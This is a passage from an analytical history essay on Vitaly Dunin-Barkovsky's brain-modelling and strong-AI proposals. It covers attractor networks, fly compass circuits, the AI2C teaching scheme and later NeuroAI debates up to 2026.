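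The group supposed that a column of human cortex has 10,000 to 50,000 neurons. For *N* = 10,000, *L* = 10 and *l* = 10, the number of states is at most 100,000,000 / 10 = 10⁷, and

*d* ≤ log(10⁷) / log(10) = 7.

Such a column could represent at most seven variables, each in ten steps. With 50,000 neurons, the limit rises to eight, which the group treats as the maximum. With 100 active neurons and 100 steps per variable, the limit falls to three.

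The limit on the number of variables depends heavily on the choice of *l*. If each variable had only two values, the same formula would allow 23 variables in the column of 10,000 neurons. The group ran no simulations with more than one variable, so the limit is untested. They also noted that several one-variable networks can together represent many variables, in which case we can infer little about a whole brain from the limit on one network.

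### Evidence from brains

The simulations show that random markers can wire a working attractor network, but not that any brain uses them. The group named no molecule that acts as such a marker, and the evidence for innate connections is compatible with many other wiring rules. Their basic rule also makes every connection equally strong in both directions. In their introduction, they wrote of Hopfield's network that such symmetry "seems to be hardly possible in live neural systems". Only the version with the travelling wave avoids this symmetry.

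In the August 2015 preprint, they called their way of making rings "physiologically possible". In the journal version, they strengthened this to "physiologically plausible", though neither version contains an experiment on brain tissue. The journal version came out on 5 January 2016, the month of Dunin-Barkovsky's deadline.

The model is even further from intelligence, since it can label inputs and represent an angle but does not reason or plan. The paper suggests uses in speech recognition, autonomous driving and drug discovery, but tests none of them.

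Ring attractors have much better support, especially in the fruit fly. As the fly turns, a single bump of activity moves around a few dozen compass cells, known as EPG neurons. According to *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026), experiments and theory both show that this circuit has the structure and dynamics of a ring attractor. The paper also calculated which inputs would best update the heading, and the result closely matched the fly's anatomy, in which two groups of cells send balanced input to the compass when the fly is at rest. Dunin-Barkovsky wanted to find principles like this, which explain why a circuit looks as it does, although here the anatomy was already known.

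Recordings from living flies fit the theory. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) reports recordings from the compass cells of flies following the edge of an odour plume. The bump stayed aligned with the fly's heading, with the wind as a landmark, and the odour did not change the bump's size. When experimenters make what the fly sees conflict with its own movement, the bump may follow only partly, jump or become unstable. A simple filter of the senses would not behave like this, and *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a 2026 review, suggests that attractor dynamics may be responsible.

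None of this evidence favours random markers. As *Allocentric flocking* (2025) points out, the fly's ring attractor is also a physical ring, which makes it look more like Amari's network than like neurons scattered through the tissue. The studies also do not report a compass with several times as many stable states as neurons, which is the most distinctive feature of the 2015 model.

The newest work, *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (November 2026), tests how much the exact wiring matters by simulating 155 neurons from the fly's compass circuit. The researchers compared the real connections with two kinds of shuffled ones, under many plausible settings for the physiology missing from the map. The real wiring was better at moving the bump in step with the fly's turning in 46 to 49 per cent of settings and worse in 3 to 9 per cent, with no clear difference in the rest. The researchers also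 worked out each compass cell's place on the ring from the connections alone. A map can therefore reveal a principle, at least when researchers already know to look for a ring.

A circuit map depends partly on how its data were processed. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares maps of the compass circuit in four flies. The number of neurons varies little, from 409 to 434, but the number of connections ranges from 15,440 to 28,942. Changing single steps in the processing of the same fly's data produced differences about as large as those between individual flies, and large enough to break trained models of the circuit. A principle such as local excitation with broad inhibition does not depend on which count is right.

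It may also hold across species whose circuits differ in detail. In flies, activity passes from the compass cells to a second group of cells and returns through a third. Bees have a direct return connection from the second group, as *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* found in 2026. Both insects keep track of their heading, so nobody could have deduced from that ability alone which of them had the shorter loop.

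## From brain mechanisms to deep learning and language, 2016 to 2023

After the January 2016 deadline passed, Dunin-Barkovsky kept working on the brain but looked for a quicker way to strong AI. In February 2018 he gave a talk in Russian on neuromorphic computing and brain mechanisms (Math-Net.Ru, *Dunin-Barkovskii, Vitalii L'vovich*). The same year he published a conference paper, "Pavlov principle and brain reverse engineering" (csauthors.net, *Witali L. Dunin-Barkowski*). He was also working with Vladimir Shakirov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. By their own account, they had spent two years trying to solve the whole problem with minimal resources. In May 2019 they set out the resulting ideas in *A Way toward Human Level Artificial Intelligence* (Dunin-Barkowski and Shakirov, 2019).

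Shakirov had already made a case for deep learning on his own in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016), which argued that superhuman AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years. He divided the human cortex by area and estimated that neural networks already did the work of 70 per cent of it at about human level. He saw no particular reason why the other 30 per cent should be much harder, although it included complex reasoning. Area is a poor measure of difficulty, however. The forecasts are Shakirov's alone, and the joint paper gives no date.

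### One mechanism for all brains

In 2015 Dunin-Barkovsky's group hoped that the brain used fewer than 1,000 circuit principles. In 2019 Dunin-Barkovsky thought a single mechanism explained how living and artificial neural networks become clever.

He and Shakirov credited the idea to Ivan Pavlov, who trained dogs to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food. Pavlov believed that a great many interacting conditioned reflexes of this kind could explain human intelligence. In 2012 a deep learning system called AlexNet won a photograph recognition contest by a wide margin. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov thought the advances that followed proved Pavlov right, because intelligent behaviour had emerged from small adjustments to very many connections.

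The obvious difficulty was backpropagation, the standard method of deep learning, which seemed impossible in a living brain. In a network with one hidden layer, backpropagation assigns the hidden neurons their share of the blame for a mistake by the formula

δ = (Wᵀe) ⊙ f′(h)

Here e is the error at the output, W holds the strengths of the connections from the hidden neurons to the output, and f′(h) measures how sensitive each hidden neuron is to its input. The sign ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. To follow this rule, a brain would have to send the error backwards through an exact copy of W, but real connections carry impulses one way. In November 2014 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced Wᵀ with a fixed table of random numbers, B:

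δ = (Be) ⊙ f′(h)

The network still learned, because its forward connections gradually changed until the random feedback pushed the hidden neurons in roughly the right direction. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov added that dopamine, serotonin and similar chemical systems seemed well suited to delivering such training signals in the brain.

This removes one reason for thinking that brains cannot learn as deep networks do, but it does not show that they do. The two men conceded that neither experiments nor theory had firmly proved the idea, and called it fairly plausible. Yet in the next paragraph they asserted "with a high degree of confidence" that deep learning is the mechanism. Shakirov had also reported less encouraging work in 2016. Researchers had surveyed a family of learning rules that use only information available at the connection itself, as a brain's rules presumably must, and found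 that backpropagation outperformed them.

Their other evidence came from vision. They wrote that the lower levels of trained networks respond in practically the same way as the corresponding stages of the vertebrate visual system. Later work makes this less persuasive. According to the Ukrainian news site Futuro, researchers led by Kohitij Kar at York University found that networks can predict brain activity accurately while relying on internal processes that the brain lacks.

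### What language adds

If every animal brain uses the same mechanism, something else must account for human intelligence. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov again followed Pavlov, who called language the second signal system. Animals respond to what they sense directly, and people also respond to words.

The 2019 argument for language is framed in engineering terms. A human brain is more than twice the size of other primates' brains, which by the paper's estimate gives it two to three times the computing power. Language carries information several orders of magnitude faster than any animal signal, so it can join many brains into something like a computer cluster. One person can use what another saw far away or long ago. A group can divide a mental task among its members, and books hold more than any of them could remember. People also use words when they think alone.

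Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov suspected that early humans invented language, as later people invented writing. Humans have changed little biologically in the last hundred thousand years, so the brain should represent a word much as it represents any other object. On this view, a machine that learns as animals do needs no special mechanism for language. It should still learn a natural language, because thousands of years of use have probably given natural languages qualities that engineers could not quickly reproduce.

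Apes are a problem for this account. If language were an invention that any good primate brain could learn, a chimpanzee raised among people should become fluent. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov say that attempts to teach other species have obviously failed. They accept that the human brain may be better designed as well as bigger, but they are less sure about the design and don't pursue the idea, although the builder of a strong AI might need to know what that difference is.

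### Sputnik, Achilles and the list of abilities

The two authors wrote that estimates of the time until strong AI ranged from zero to infinity. As a precedent, they cited "optimistic" forecasters who at the beginning of 1957 expected an artificial satellite within 50 years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October.

The comparison is weak. Anyone who expected to wait decades for a satellite had overlooked the plans that the United States and the Soviet Union both announced in 1955. Engineers also knew the speed a satellite needed to stay in orbit, but nobody had a comparable figure for intelligence. And one surprise in rocketry is little evidence of how often optimists are right.

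Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov did not think the lack of a definition of AGI mattered much. Inventors built aeroplanes without first agreeing on what counted as flight. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov did quote one definition with some approval, "an intelligence, which is not weaker than any human intelligence". A jury could apply this definition, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should build.

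They objected more strongly to roadmaps. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had proposed reaching powerful AI through a long series of small, realistic steps. Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov compared this with Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise because he must first reach each place it has just left. Handbooks of psychology and philosophy already list an enormous number of human abilities, and researchers keep adding more, so a team that worked through them all might never finish. Most of these abilities probably rest on a few basic skills, but nobody knows which, so it would be better to build a system that learns how to learn.

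They also suggested that the time required could grow exponentially, with an exponent about as large as the number of words in a vocabulary. They did not derive this estimate, and there is no obvious way to do so. The general complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to Dunin-Barkovsky's own 2015 plan to find the brain's circuit principles one by one, which included no way of telling when the list was complete.

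### AI2C: a machine with human teachers

They proposed the Adaptive Integrator of Artificial Intelligence Competences, or AI2C, instead of a roadmap. It begins with a computer that has cameras, microphones and touch sensors, and can respond with pictures and sound. The builders install trained modules that each handle some kind of sensory input intelligently, taking them from programs that others have published on sites such as GitHub. Shakirov had described this approach in 2016, when he wrote about downloading ready-made networks for vision, speech or reasoning and tuning them for a final task.

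One module, the "Adaptator", has to be new. It learns to make the machine's output meet the demands of its human operators, and it can draw on a record of all the machine's inputs and outputs over its lifetime. The operators watch the machine and push it to behave more like a person, much as teachers bring up a child. They don't need a theory of intelligence to do this.

Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov supposed that this was "the shortest way to AGI". AI2C is modelled on the success of AlexNet, where people supplied the correct labels for photographs and the network learned to recognise what was in them. It differs from both routes Dunin-Barkovsky had described in 2012, which were programming intelligence by hand and reproducing the brain's mechanisms.

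The analogy leaves out a difference in scale. AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. If an operator corrected an AI2C machine every ten seconds for eight hours a day, it would take about 417 working days to make as many corrections, at 2,880 a day. Human behaviour is also far more varied than the contents of photographs. The AI2C proposal included a partial solution, which was to let robots share their recorded experience. If the robots process sensory data with the same trained network, one can learn directly from another's records, much as people learn from textbooks. The hope was that this would start a "robotic cultural evolution".

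They left the hardest part of the design open. When the machine gives a foolish answer, the fault may lie in its vision module, its speech module or the way the Adaptator combined them. They did not explain how the Adaptator would locate the fault, or whether it could retrain the other modules. They built no prototype, and described the paper as presenting "just the ideas". To measure progress, they suggested a yearly competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which human judges would rank the machines by intelligence.

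### Imminent in 2020, unattained in 2023

Dunin-Barkovsky returned to the subject in editorials for two collections of papers in *Frontiers in Neurorobotics*. The first, Dunin-Barkowski (2020), appeared in *Toward and Beyond Human-Level AI* in December 2020. He made two statements that were too vague to be proved wrong, writing that "the era of strong AI is imminent" but ending by saying that the prospects remained uncertain and there was still a chance of success soon.

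He listed four directions for the field without ranking them. For the first, he cited Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. The second direction was new mathematics. The third was Lillicrap's search for the brain's counterpart of backpropagation, which might speed up machine learning, and the fourth was AI2C.

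Sutton's lesson is hard to reconcile with the rest. If computing power matters most in the long run, then careful study of the brain and patient teaching by humans both look like detours. Dunin-Barkovsky did not discuss this conflict.

By January 2023 he was more cautious. In *Toward and beyond human-level AI, volume II*, he and Alexander Gorban, a mathematician at Leicester and Nizhny Novgorod, wrote that AI systems were still specialised gadgets and that universal, human-type intelligence "still remains unattained" (Dunin-Barkowski and Gorban, 2023). They cited surveys in which many experts thought the problem very hard and could not say when anyone would solve it. They added that it was still not clear what could be done to reach the goal, although Dunin-Barkowski had named the shortest way less than four years earlier.

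They considered slow learning one of the biggest obstacles, and Gorban's mathematics offered some hope of overcoming it. The angle between two random directions in a space of *n* dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√*n* in size. That is 0.58 in three dimensions but 0.01 in 10,000, where almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. A single neuron with many inputs can therefore learn to respond to one item and ignore nearly all the others, perhaps after one example. Real data are less scattered than random points, so the benefit depends on how many dimensions the data effectively have.

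In the editorial, Dunin-Barkovsky and Gorban also welcomed the "grand modern trend" of returning to the brain. They asked for more attention to the cerebellum, citing evidence that it takes part in emotion, reward, vision and creative tasks. In 2010 Dunin-Barkovsky had thought that its basic principles were understood, but now he and Gorban regretted that theorists and experimenters still disagreed about even the "crude details" of its circuit.

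They wrote one sentence about danger, saying that the safety of AI systems should have priority "without any doubts". For this they cited *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, which is about AI systems that someone has secretly tampered with, so they may have meant security more than loss of control. In 2020 Dunin-Barkovsky had cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but only to explain why so few people worked on strong AI. Shakirov was much more worried. He wrote in 2016 that it might be presumptuous to assume that people could control machines cleverer than themselves.

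The journal received the second editorial on 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The editorial mentions neither ChatGPT nor language models in general. It is the latest item in csauthors.net's list of Dunin-Barkovsky's papers, and he does not appear to have published a view of the systems that followed. Gorban died in September 2025, according to DAMDID's *Alexander N. Gorban*, a notice from a conference held in his memory. Dunin-Barkovsky seems never to have given a date for strong AI; the January 2016 deadline was for a scheme of the brain.

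### How the builders did it

He was right that language would become central to general AI, and that developers would rely on people to steer their systems towards behaviour that nobody can fully define. But developers do this in a different order from AI2C. They first train one large network to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text written by millions of people, and only then use human examples and ratings to shape its answers. The network doesn't need a body or separate modules to begin with, though developers may add sensors and outside tools.

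Shakirov had come closer to this by himself in 2016. He concentrated on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 12 is like having to choose among 12 equally likely words. From Claude Shannon's old estimate of how predictable English is, Shakirov calculated a lower limit for human readers:

2^(0.648 × 5.5) ≈ 11.8

Here 0.648 is the number of bits per character, and 5.5 is the average length of a word in characters, including its space. He expected that models with low enough perplexity would write coherent stories and reason consistently as a by-product of better prediction. In the joint paper three years later, he and Dunin-Barkovsky praised language at length but did not propose large-scale word prediction as the way to acquire it.

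By October 2026, language models were writing and debugging software and solving open problems in mathematics, without anyone having first produced a scheme of the human brain. Zador, Fellous and colleagues acknowledge these abilities in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a paper that argues for brain-based AI.

In AI2C, Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov wanted a machine that kept a lifelong record and went on learning from its teachers, a goal that still seems ahead of practice. Zador and colleagues point out that most deployed systems still stop learning from experience when their training ends. To improve on such a system, its developers generally have to train a successor.

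### Does AI still need the brain?

Dunin-Barkovsky and Gorban welcomed the appeal *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022). Its 27 signatories included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Jeff Hawkins, whom Dunin-Barkovsky had praised in 2010. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if an observer cannot tell its behaviour from the real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam.

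The reasoning behind the test goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that abstract thought is recent, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and rests on skills of perception and movement that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Most of the work therefore lies in matching animals' abilities, and the remaining step to human intelligence should be fairly small.

Like the signatories of 2022, Dunin-Barkovsky and Shakirov thought of human intelligence as animal intelligence with language added. They believed that deep learning had largely supplied the animal part, whereas the signatories thought it was still missing. Later developments have fit neither view well, because developers got language working first and used it to reach advanced mathematics without building a machine that could convincingly do what a beaver does.

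The 2026 paper, which came out of a workshop of about seventy people at the US National Science Foundation, makes much the same three criticisms of current AI as the 2022 appeal: it handles the physical world badly, learns inflexibly, and wastes energy and data. Zador and colleagues write that AI can pass the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table. They concede that further scaling may well bring gains, but maintain that the three gaps are faults of architecture that scaling alone is unlikely to close.

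Their claim about scaling is a forecast. Engineers already use language models to direct robots, and even if robots need a new architecture, it does not have to be modeled on the brain.

The historical argument for neuroscience is better. Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries about the visual cortex led to convolutional networks such as AlexNet, and studies of animal learning inspired reinforcement learning. But engineers took one idea at a time from the brain and discarded most of the biology, and with vision this took decades. This record supports asking neuroscientists for ideas, but it gives little support to the 2012 plan, under which engineers would have waited for a scheme of the whole brain.

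Michael Arbib, who has worked on brain theory since the 1960s, sees value in the exchange but doubts that more detail is always better. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (Arbib, 2025) describes language models as "very different from biological brains". The Russian computer scientist Alexander Kugaevskikh told RT much the same about the best neural networks in September 2026. Arbib notes that some real neurons are so complicated that simulating one might take as much circuitry as many artificial neurons. He also warns that a network can reproduce recordings from a brain without helping anyone understand how the brain works. Dunin-Barkovsky could have accepted that warning because he wanted to find the brain's principles, but it matters less to a company that wants only a capable machine.

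The brain's clearest advantage is its low energy use. The 2022 appeal puts the energy used to train GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours and the brain's power at about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain could run for about 5,700 years on the energy that trained GPT-3, which is now an old and small model. Arbib replies that the comparison should be per user, because one trained model serves many millions of people. His correction narrows the gap much more for a chat service than for a robot that must carry its own battery.

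Arbib also rejects a newer argument for imitating the brain, one based on safety, which Dunin-Barkovsky and Gorban had made a priority. At a workshop in November 2024, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault called the human brain the only safe general intelligence we have. Arbib answered that history and current events are full of examples of human intelligence that was far from safe.
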